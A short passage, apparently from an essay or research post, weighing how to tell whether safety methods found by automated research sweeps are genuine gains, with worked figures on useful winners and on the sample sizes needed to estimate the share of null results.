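Chen and colleagues consider their own task safer to automate because they judge methods by benchmarks chosen in advance rather than by a person's impression of the research, which removes one source of error. Most of their winning methods also did well on both hidden benchmarks and audits, which is good evidence against the narrowest kind of overfitting. But someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks and audits capture the danger. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this step, but they offer an argument rather than a measured error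 rate, so their paper doesn't show how many gains are misleading.

If only half of the genuine gains on the metric also made models safer, 256 of the 560 winners in the 40% row (46%) would be useful. In the 10% row, 32% would be useful.

Retesting a random sample of everything a sweep tried would measure the null share directly, provided the retest uses an evaluation that played no part in the search. A sample of 100 methods would estimate the share to within about ten percentage points, and a sample of 400 would halve that error. Estimating the rate of improvements when they are rare takes a larger sample. If 2 of 100 methods were real improvements, the true rate among all the methods tried could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.
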